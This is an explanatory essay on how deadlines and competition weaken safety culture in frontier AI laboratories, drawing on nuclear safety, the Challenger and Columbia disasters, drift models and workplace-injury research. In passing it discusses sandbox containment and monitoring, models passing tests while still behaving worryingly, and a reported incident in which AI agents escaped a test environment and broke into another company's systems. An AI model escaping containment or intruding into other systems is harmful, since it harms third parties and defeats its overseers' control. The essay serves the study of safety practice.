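# Safety culture in AI laboratories under deadlines and competition

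## What is a safety culture, and what pressures act on it in an AI laboratory?

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The term comes from nuclear power and has since spread to aviation, hospitals and chemical plants. People now also apply it to frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies work to tight launch dates and compete with close rivals while building a technology that they themselves call hazardous.

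The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. It used the term again in 1988 but left the meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), better known as INSAG-4, defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group explained "overriding" by stating that an operator's safety policy should make plain that plant safety comes first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules".

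INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide (clear responsibilities, enough staff and money, training, rewards), and the response of the people who work inside it. The group added that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". The document records what experts agreed a good nuclear organisation looks like. It describes good practices in the present tense, as if plants already followed them, and explains that the aim is to promote them. It does not test whether organisations with these traits have fewer accidents, which psychologists later studied with surveys.

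### The safety work in a frontier laboratory

An AI model gets its behaviour from training on huge amounts of text, code and other data. Nobody, including the people who trained it, can reliably predict what it will do by inspecting the finished program, so laboratories have to test it. The work that a team in a hurry can shorten or skip falls roughly into five parts.

- Capability tests check whether a model can do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or without supervision, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a pathogen, or carrying out long projects unaided. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out with better instructions, better tools and repeated attempts. A team short of time can run fewer tasks, or test an earlier version than the one the company releases.
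- In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people inside and outside the company try to make the model break its own rules. This work has no natural end, and the calendar usually supplies one.
- Containment matters because many tests let a model write and run code. Staff put it in a sealed environment with no route to real systems, and each new test needs its own check that the seal holds. The quick way is to copy an old set-up, or to leave an internet connection open because one task needs a download.
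- Laboratory staff use new models before the public does, often to write the company's own software. Monitoring of this internal use means that automated systems and human reviewers go through records of what the models did. The work often has no launch date attached, so a busy team can put it off without anyone outside noticing.
- For the release decision, someone gathers the results, and an executive or committee decides whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or hold it back. The results may reach them late, or after the company has already announced a date.

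In most of this work, somebody has to judge how much is enough. A rule can require red-teaming, but it is much harder to write a rule that makes the red team inventive.

### The document, the habit and the survey

A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually name a few areas of danger, set thresholds in each, and list the safeguards the company should have in place once a model crosses a threshold. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

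A laboratory can have such a document without having a safety culture. For example, its framework might require two weeks of tests on the final version of every model, but the final version of its next model is ready only three days before launch. The team relies on tests of an earlier version and writes a careful memo explaining that the two versions hardly differ. Nothing goes wrong. At the next launch the memo is shorter, and at the one after that nobody writes one, although the framework on the company's website has not changed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which a departure from a standard comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

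Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture, had a method for cases like this. According to a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, the investigator should look for conflicts between what an organisation visibly does and the values it professes, then ask what drives the behaviour. In the imaginary laboratory, the answer would be the launch date. The IAEA group faced a similar difficulty because it expected every organisation that read its description to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added lists of things an outsider could check.

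Safety climate is a narrower concept than safety culture. It is what employees say, in a survey at one time, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. Griffin and Curcuruto, in a review of the research, define it as shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. A climate survey at the imaginary laboratory might well reveal the problem before any outsider noticed it, because the staff know about the missing memos, but it might not if by then they no longer see anything odd.

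### How a team comes to have a safety norm

The habits in a safety culture are largely social norms. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. This definition comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who calls the two beliefs empirical and normative expectations. Someone who would finish a safety test even if every colleague skipped it is acting on conviction rather than a social norm, but most people are influenced more by what their colleagues do and think. A norm can therefore fail without anyone changing their opinion of safety. For example, ten engineers may each privately think the full test matters, yet cut it short because each assumes the other nine are cutting it short.

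Two of the questions the IAEA group suggested asking plant staff correspond closely to these beliefs, though the group did not use the language of norms. The question "Are procedures strictly followed even when quicker methods are available?" is about what others do. The other question, whether managers and peers respect a good attitude to safety, is about what others approve of.

People in a new team have little shared experience on which to base their beliefs about safety. The founders shape those beliefs, often without meaning to, when they choose the first recruits, run the first launches, and decide in front of everyone whether a failed test is a reason to wait. People who join later take those launches as the way things are done. After that, people learn much of the culture from what is rewarded. INSAG-4 warns against incentives that depend on output alone, and against punishing mistakes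 in a way that leads people to hide them. The equivalent in an AI laboratory would be promoting people who ship models while giving no reward to someone whose test stopped one.

The first time somebody asks to delay a release, the staff learn from how managers respond. Suppose a tester reports, two days before launch, that the model gives real help with a request it should refuse, and she asks for another week. If her manager moves the date and thanks her in front of the team, her colleagues learn that people at the lab do stop launches and that others approve. They learn the opposite if the launch goes ahead and she is left off the next project, and they will probably remember that longer than anything in the lab's safety framework. INSAG-4 describes a similar case at a nuclear plant, where staff worry about delays in restarting the plant for safety reasons and managers use the conversation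 to show that safety comes first.

Some evidence supports the claim about managers. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of earlier workplace studies, found that employees' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the parts of safety climate. The claim about founders and first delays is mostly reasoning from the definition of a norm. There is less research on what produces a good safety climate than on what one predicts, a gap that He (2019) set out to narrow in *How is safety climate formed*.

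### Schedule pressure, competitive pressure and common risk

"Pressure" on safety can refer to at least three different situations, and a laboratory can be in all of them at once.

Schedule pressure is pressure to finish by a date, whoever set the date and whether or not a rival exists. For example, a company might have booked a hall for its developer conference in June and want to show its new model there. If the tests run late, the company can decide for itself to move the announcement, though doing so would be embarrassing and cost money.

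Competitive pressure comes from what an organisation could lose if a rival releases first. The same company hears in May that a competitor will release a similar model within days. Nobody has set a date for the company to meet, but it may now lose customers, investors and staff with every further week of testing. Postponing its own launch does not remove this pressure, because the rival's plans stay the same. A utility that keeps a reactor shut for safety reasons also loses revenue, but it seldom loses its market to another utility that restarted sooner, so the nuclear advice on schedules may not apply to companies competing to release first.

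A common risk is a possible loss that would fall on all members of a group, including those who did nothing to cause it. Suppose criminals use one laboratory's poorly tested model to shut down a hospital network, and governments respond by halting releases across the industry. Laboratories that tested their models carefully would be unable to release them too. It is hard to predict whether such a risk makes laboratories more or less careful, because it gives each one a reason to want every laboratory to take care, but also a reason to doubt that its own care will make much difference.

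There is some evidence from ordinary workplaces that different demands have different effects. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior*, a meta-analysis, separates demands that people tend to experience as a challenge, such as tight deadlines, from demands that merely get in their way, such as contradictory instructions. The challenging kind had almost no link with injuries, so we shouldn't assume that every deadline does harm. However, Bronkhorst (2015), in *Behaving safely under pressure*, studied more than 6,000 Dutch healthcare workers and found a direct link between work pressure and less safe behaviour, though a good safety climate somewhat reduced the harm. Nurses on a crowded ward face something like schedule pressure, but they aren't racing another hospital, so we can learn little from the study about organisations that are racing competitors.

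### Measuring climate, and what the measurements predict

A climate survey asks employees how far they agree with statements about their workplace. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) sorted the questions researchers had used into topics: management's commitment, training and rewards, the quality of safety procedures, the supervisor's support, communication among colleagues, how dangerous the work feels, and work pressure. If a survey counts pressure to take shortcuts as part of a bad climate, any link it finds between the two is partly a result of how it defines them.

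Researchers can use the answers in two ways. They can compare individuals, asking whether the person who sees a poor climate is the one who gets hurt. Or they can combine the answers of a work group or a whole organisation and compare groups. Christian and colleagues accepted combined survey answers as a group's climate only where the members agreed closely enough, on the principle that a climate people do not share is not a climate. They pooled 90 studies in all, from steel mills, sawmills, hospitals, restaurants and chemical plants among other places, with these results:

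| Whose climate | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.49 (31 samples, 15,327 people) | −0.14 (27 samples, 27,639 people) |
| Groups | 0.51 (10 samples, 598 groups) | −0.39 (13 samples, 421 groups) |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The figures include a correction for the imprecision of the questionnaires. Squaring −0.39 gives about 0.15, which means that variation in climate is associated with roughly 15 per cent of the variation in accidents between groups. For individuals, the figure is only about 2 per cent. One person's answers reflect her temperament and luck as well as the workplace, and much of that individual variation cancels out in a group. Among the broad factors that Christian and colleagues compared, group climate had the strongest correlation with accidents. Individuals' knowledge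 of how to work safely had a correlation of only −0.11 with accidents, too weak to distinguish from zero, though that estimate used just three samples.

The table's middle column obscures a difference relevant to laboratories. Climate correlated more strongly with voluntary safety behaviour (0.59 for individuals), such as raising a concern or helping a colleague, than with following compulsory rules (0.48). The margins of error overlap, so this is only a hint. But it fits the idea that culture matters most where rules leave people room for judgement, and they leave a lot of room in red-teaming.

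Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, studied workplace safety in terms of job demands, which wear workers down, and job resources, which help them. The demand that explained the most variation differed by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most in every industry they examined. The consistent result for supportive environments is mildly encouraging for applying the findings to a new industry, but the most harmful demand in an AI company may not be the same as in a steel mill.

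### Is "poor safety culture" only hindsight?

Investigators tend to find a poor safety culture after an accident. Griffin and Curcuruto note that reviews of major accidents consistently identify features of management that contributed to them. A sceptic can reply that investigators would find hurried managers and unread memos in almost any large organisation, including the many that had no accident that year. On that view, the diagnosis explains nothing, because no accident could count as evidence against it. The objection has some historical support, since the term began as a diagnosis of the Chernobyl accident.

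A survey avoids this objection if it is taken before the accidents it is meant to predict, because the prediction can turn out wrong. The researcher records which groups have a poor safety climate, then counts the accidents that follow. But only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled followed workplaces over time, and many climate studies used injuries that had already happened. An injury can worsen people's view of their employer, so in those studies the accident may have caused the poor climate that the survey found.

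Beus and colleagues examined whether safety climate predicts injuries or past injuries shape how people answer climate surveys. They report that a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found a correlation of −0.33 between climate and injuries when the survey came before the injuries and −0.22 when it came after, which supports climate as a predictor. But Clarke had mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. When Beus and colleagues separated them, past injuries predicted a group's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate therefore does help predict accidents, but less well than the headline correlation of −0.39 suggests, because some of that figure probably reflects accidents shaping the answers. The link also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a laboratory that changes its staff and products every few months would have to repeat the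 survey often.

A larger obstacle to using these numbers for AI is that they concern injuries at work, where the person who takes the shortcut is often the one who gets hurt. When a laboratory cuts a test short, most of the possible harm falls on strangers. The worst outcomes are also, one hopes, too rare for a statistical correlation. For workplace safety research, Christian and colleagues recommend counting "microaccidents", mishaps that need only basic first aid, because they are more frequent than serious injuries. The IAEA group likewise suggested tracking the backlog of pending work orders and the time that safety systems spend out of service. A laboratory could survey its teams before a launch and then count the planned tests that nobody finished, the hours when monitoring was off, and the models that reached something outside their test environment. It would need to count these whether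 or not harm followed, and make sure that staff had no reason to avoid reporting them. An American audit that Beus and colleagues cite suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or the loss of a bonus.

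## How do deadlines weaken safety norms?

A climate survey can show that a group's safety norms have weakened, but not how it happened. Most of what researchers know about how norms weaken comes from detailed studies of accidents and struggling factories. These studies trace the normalization of deviance through years of decisions. They also describe companies where many people each save a little money or effort and together approach a safety limit that none of them can see, and teams that skip maintenance to meet a target and suffer the consequences months later.

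### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the joint's original design. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk". As the joint problems grew in number and severity, NASA played them down in briefings to its own management.

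Diane Vaughan developed her idea of normalization of deviance from this case. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book of the same name, stresses that the people involved were following their organisation's norms rather than breaking them. With the O-rings, the process went roughly like this:

1. Engineers found erosion on the seals that went beyond what they had expected.
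2. They analysed it, concluded that they understood it and that the shuttle could tolerate it, and defended that conclusion in the formal review NASA held before each flight.
3. The shuttle flew and came back, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
4. When more erosion appeared, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted, and no longer against the original expectation.

The engineers also kept trying fixes, which "seemed to work" because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*.

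Production pressure gave everyone at NASA a reason to accept the reassuring analysis. Tight schedules, scarce resources and competition for funds had made trading safety against time and cost an ordinary part of an engineer's job. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short note on Vaughan's book from an American patient-safety site, points out that she looked beyond the popular explanation that managers simply wanted to launch on time. She put much of the blame on the way knowledge was scattered around the organisation. She called this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour and the chain of reporting keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

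These conditions combined on the night before the launch. In an emergency teleconference with NASA on 27 January, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the cold seals could fail. Thiokol first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius). Its management then reversed that advice, although the engineers still disagreed. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent problems with the seals, the first written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

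*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof at NASA had reversed by the night before the Challenger launch. Earlier, someone had to show that a flight was safe before it could go ahead, but now the people urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. The engineers did not have enough evidence about cold seals to convince NASA's managers. A lack of data stops a launch when the rule is to prove it safe, but lets it go ahead when the rule is to prove it unsafe. Deadlines tend to make this worse, because a team that is short of time collects less data.

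### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That sounds reassuring, but it was weak evidence. Suppose that every flight has the same probability p of ending in disaster. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. The largest p for which this is still at least 5 per cent is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

At 95 per cent confidence, the record was compatible with a loss rate of up to about 11.7 per cent, or more than one flight in nine. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent.

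The calculation favors NASA in one respect, because it treats all flights as alike. The weather at the 28 January launch was much colder than the engineers thought safe, so safe flights in warmer weather were even weaker evidence that this one would be safe. The calculation also counts only shuttle losses. Erosion on a seal is a partial failure, and a reviewer who looks only at whether the shuttle came back ignores that evidence.

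The same reasoning applies to AI models. If a laboratory has released ten models without a catastrophe, that record alone rules out only a risk above about 26 per cent per release. Other evidence, such as capability tests, may well show that the true risk is far lower. But each new model can usually do more than the last, so earlier releases are an even poorer guide to the next one than earlier flights are.

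### Columbia and the February 2004 target

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in early 2003 after a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed such debris. The shuttle's heat-protection tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet debris hit Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to approve the flight if they had known this would happen. On later flights, shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and staff came to think of foam strikes as a repair job between flights.

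The foam that destroyed Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a thick piece near the point where the shuttle joins the tank. The Board found six earlier cases of foam coming off the same place:

| Launch | Size of the missing foam | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Recorded a formal anomaly, and closed it after repairing the tiles, with no mention of correcting the foam |
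| January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Recorded an anomaly, suspected trapped gas, and made small vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Recorded two anomalies; one office accepted the damage as a flight risk, the other said there was no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed until after the 2003 accident |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nobody noticed until after the 2003 accident |
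| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Recorded no anomaly, and asked the tank's managers to look for the cause |

Recording a problem as a formal anomaly could delay the next launch, because NASA first had to solve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew. In October 2002, NASA's photo analysts recommended recording a loss of foam as an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier case it knew about. The committee responsible decided against it. The committee asked for a report on the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November, and then let the due date move until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA would fly twice before finding out why the foam had come off.

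At the time, managers were aiming to add a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station by February 2004, which would complete a stage of its construction. The Board concluded that this goal encouraged them to continue flying after the October strike. Having to solve a problem before the next launch could delay this work, whereas a report with a movable deadline would not. But the Board also thought that managers had been "conditioned over time" to see foam as harmless. The February 2004 target cannot explain the decisions of 1983, 1990 and 1992, because they came long before it. It is more likely that years of safe returns had made the foam look harmless and that the target then discouraged managers from checking whether it was.

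NASA's vocabulary made this easier. It called a problem "in-family" if it had seen, analysed and understood it before, and by 2003 staff used that label for foam strikes. Performance outside the permitted limits could also count as in-family if the shuttle programme specifically approved it. But Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* records that NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off. The safe returns did not make up for this. NASA knew of four earlier losses of foam from the left ramp, and by the formula above, four safe returns are compatible with a risk of up to 53 per cent each time.

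No rival was racing NASA to deliver Node 2, so Columbia was a case of schedule pressure without competitive pressure. If the Board is right about the effect of the target, a self-imposed deadline can be enough to keep an organisation from stopping.

### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

Vaughan followed one fault through one organisation, while Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain why very different organisations end up in a similar position. After decades of studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, he had come to think that searching for human errors after an accident was not very useful.

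Rasmussen's model treats the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, costs are so high that the company fails; beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Management pushes work away from high costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. People also vary their methods from day to day, which he compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Together, this variation and the two steady pushes will very likely move the work towards the safety boundary. A deadline strengthens both pushes because slow methods become more expensive and everyone has more to do.

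Staff quickly notice when they go over budget or work late, but they may not notice that they are getting close to the safety boundary, particularly in a system with several layers of protection. Suppose a laboratory makes ten mistakes a year setting up sealed test environments, and three teams independently check for them. Each check catches nine mistakes out of ten, so one in a thousand gets past all three, and a model escapes about once a century. If one busy team stops checking, a model escapes about once in ten years. The team saves time and will probably see no bad result for years. If a second team also stops, the laboratory can expect about one escape a year, although each team has dropped only one check and may believe that the others are still doing theirs.

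Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. His diagram of the causes includes the ship's design, excess passengers, overloaded lorries, time pressure, a change in docking procedure and the crew's working patterns. Different people had made these decisions at different times, and none of them could easily see the whole picture during their daily work. An ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour was then enough to set off the accident. Rasmussen argues that if that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later.

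He also points out that people almost never follow work instructions to the letter. When civil servants want to strike without stopping work, they follow every rule. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident. This is a good reason not to treat every skipped step in a laboratory as a sign of decline. It matters whether the skipped steps are the ones keeping people away from the boundary.

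In Rasmussen's model, a campaign for safety culture can counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while someone keeps it up. A wider safety margin may not help much either, because people tend to adapt and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to find the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people doing the work. This would be difficult in an AI laboratory, where researchers are often still working out which behaviour is dangerous.

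His evidence comes largely from accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. He does not measure how strong either push is, so the model can explain why practice drifts in a particular direction, but it cannot predict how fast it drifts or how much difference a given deadline makes.

### Time taken from maintenance

A team under pressure can often immediately increase its output by dropping work whose benefits come later. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, call the result a capability trap. They treat output as the product of the hours people work and the capability of the process they use. Capability builds slowly through maintenance, training and improvement, and declines slowly without them.

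A hypothetical testing team has 40 hours a week. It spends 32 running tests, at one test an hour, and 8 maintaining its tools. If it stops maintenance before a launch, it can run 40 tests a week, an increase of 25 per cent. But if the neglected tools lose 2 per cent of their usefulness each week, the team completes about 31 tests a week after twelve weeks, fewer than when it started, and about 24 after six months. By then it is so far behind that it cannot spare 8 hours for maintenance, so the tools continue to get worse. To restore them, it would have to run even fewer tests for a while.

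Managers may learn the wrong lesson from the effects of pressure. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Its manager thinks people are slacking and puts pressure on them. They find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees only the six-hour gain and concludes that the pressure worked three times as well as it did. When performance falls months later, the staff seem to be slacking again, so the manager applies more pressure.

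Workers have good reasons not to correct the manager. At one company, development engineers had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". At another, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's defects would be discovered first. Promotions went to people who rescued projects at the last minute. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company, who had noticed that preventing a crisis didn't help anyone's career.

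The evidence for the trap comes from more than a dozen case studies. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes the most detailed of these, for which the researchers held 64 interviews with 56 people in one division of an American carmaker. They chose to compare a great success with a failure, both led by the same executive. The successful project cut manufacturing time from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, which aimed to improve how engineers developed new products, missed most of its goals.

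The chemical company Du Pont also provides a rough comparison. It had been spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the Du Pont plants that adopted a programme based on the model, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7 per cent. At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same programme, maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, as the model predicts, but pumps later ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. These results are encouraging, though plants that volunteer for such a programme may have better managers to begin with.

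Most of these figures concern productivity, which may not suffer when an AI laboratory neglects safety work. If a factory neglects a pump, the pump eventually breaks, output falls, and somebody has to deal with it. A laboratory that neglects a test environment or monitoring system may still release models on time, so it may not get even this late warning.

### Applying the mechanisms to AI laboratories

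Barkett and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, believe that theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply normalization of deviance to frontier laboratories. They use Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases, and add a loss of independent oversight to the conditions that Vaughan described. Their argument mixes facts about AI companies with conclusions drawn from the older disasters:

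| Condition | What they document about AI | What they infer by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A few laboratories compete closely, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | People who argue for caution now carry the burden of proof, as at NASA |
| False assurance | Developers use test scores as evidence of safety, though models can pass and still behave in worrying ways | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
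| Structural secrecy | Several safety researchers left and said publicly that products were taking priority | Safety findings do not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weak oversight | Laboratories write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Standards can slip even if everyone acts in good faith |

The facts about oversight are the easiest to check, because laboratories publish their frameworks. However, "erosion" seems the wrong word for an industry that never had strong outside oversight. The claim about the burden of proof has much less support. The works that Barkett and colleagues cite for it include a 2014 book about superintelligence and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, both published too early to include evidence of how today's laboratories decide on a launch. Establishing the claim would require records of release meetings, which are rarely public.

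They also cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but it would be evidence of normalized deviance only if staff had already seen similar, smaller failures and grown used to them.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that frontier laboratories have no fixed standard to depart from. NASA had a written rule against debris from the tank, so the Board could measure how far practice had moved away from it. Frontier laboratories are young companies that are still working out good practice while they release products. Barkett and colleagues recognise this and think it makes matters worse, since whatever the industry does becomes the standard. The lack of a fixed standard also makes their claim harder to test, because the best available baseline is a laboratory's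 own framework, which the laboratory can rewrite. Barkett and colleagues also accept that people in AI talk about these dangers far more openly than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof". A company might rewrite its framework because its standards are slipping or because it has learned something. The paper suggests a way to tell the difference but does not test it. If the company is learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive over time.

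### Did the managers know what they were doing?

A simpler explanation, which scholars call the "amoral calculator" model, is that managers understand the danger and take the risk because they expect to gain from it. According to Psych Safety, the Presidential Commission and the press had settled on a version of this model in which NASA's managers knowingly overrode the engineers to protect the schedule, and Vaughan wrote her book to argue against that version.

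The records support Vaughan's view that people at NASA did not think they were doing something forbidden. Engineers documented the O-ring erosion openly, and NASA handled the foam strikes in formal reviews. People who think they are breaking rules usually try to keep it out of the files. The officials who gave the final approval for Challenger did not know about the engineers' objections, so they cannot have weighed them against the schedule.

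But not everyone cuts corners unknowingly. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' reasons and still reversed the advice not to launch within hours. They may have sincerely come to believe that the launch was safe, but from outside, such a convenient change of mind looks much like a calculated risk. The engineers in the "liars' club" knew that they were hiding defects. Both explanations can be true of one organisation, where workers know that they are cutting corners and senior managers have no idea.

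The two explanations call for different remedies. People who weigh the risks of breaking a rule should respond to heavier penalties and a greater chance of getting caught. Penalties do little for people who think they are following the rules, and Barkett and colleagues doubt that extra rules alone would help, since staff can normalize a departure while completing every required process. Punishment could also do harm where workers already conceal problems from their managers. It would help an AI laboratory to know whether staff record skipped tests openly, which suggests they have come to see the practice as normal, or hide them, which suggests they know it is wrong.

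### How often does drift end in disaster?

These accounts show how safety norms weaken, but not how often that ends in failure. Vaughan, the Columbia Board and Rasmussen all worked backwards from accidents. Barkett and colleagues, who acknowledge this limit, chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The sceptic's point about hindsight also applies, because these accounts leave out organisations that accepted similar departures from their rules and had no accident. Some of those departures were probably harmless, or even improvements on a bad rule.

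Barkett and colleagues also cite Sedlar and others, who reviewed 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found signs of normalized deviance in every industry. This suggests the process is widespread. But researchers who apply a concept to an industry are likely to find examples of it, so the review cannot show what share of organisations normalize deviance, or how many of those come to harm.

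The Columbia Board found a small version of the same problem in its own data. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the left ramp, including the fatal one, happened on Columbia's flights. The Board concluded that Columbia had probably not lost foam more often than other shuttles, but had been photographed more often. What at first looked like a pattern NASA should have spotted could be explained by the cameras, which had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of the 30 flown by another shuttle, Discovery.

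## How large is the measured effect of deadlines and competition on safety?

Studies that compare many cases avoid one weakness of accident investigations because they include cases where nothing went wrong. Few settings allow such a study, since it requires many similar pieces of work done under different amounts of pressure and a measure of how each turned out. Research on drug approvals, workplace injuries, protein research and online experiments comes close enough to be useful, although none of it involves AI laboratories.

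### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine can go on sale. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions, at first about 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs it approved.

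They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
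| The company stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 2 in 100 of the other drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons, a ratio of 5.5 would imply that about 10 in 100 of the drugs approved near a deadline did too, with a confidence interval of 3 to 36 in 100. The interval is wide because safety withdrawals are rare.

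These are the estimates as first published, and the FDA objected to the data behind them. So few drugs were withdrawn that correcting the dates or outcomes of a handful of drugs could change the ratios a lot. The ratios are therefore better evidence that deadlines matter than of how large their effect is.

The comparison is also flawed because reviewers can approve easy applications early, so the drugs still under review near a deadline may have more doubtful evidence. Those drugs might have caused more problems even without a deadline. Drugs approved shortly after a deadline are a fairer comparison because their reviews took at least as long.

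### Injuries at companies that only just meet a forecast

Financial analysts forecast large companies' earnings, and a company's share price may fall if it misses the forecast. A manager who expects to fall slightly short can try to close the gap by getting more work out of staff or postponing some spending. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether employees get hurt more often when this happens.

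The researchers couldn't observe earnings pressure directly, so they picked out firms that had met or barely beaten the earnings forecast. Their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), cites earlier research that found such firms more likely to manage their earnings than firms that beat the forecast comfortably. The injury figures came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, and covered injuries serious enough to need time off or professional medical attention. The sample contained 868 firms and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces such as shops and factories, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article by the two researchers reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers.

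Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. According to OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication, data from 2002 to 2011 showed injury rates of about one worker in 24 at these firms and one in 27 at the others. That difference of about 12 per cent would mean about 46 more injuries a year at a firm with 10,000 employees.

Caskey and Ozel's study was observational, so something else could have caused both the earnings and the injuries. But the most obvious alternatives do not fit the results very well. Injury rates were higher at firms that met or narrowly beat their forecasts than at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. If a rush of orders had raised both profits and injuries, the firms that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had the most injuries. If bad managers had caused both poor results and accidents, the firms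 that missed should have had the most. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and oversight. Repenning and Sterman saw managers in struggling factories make the same cuts.

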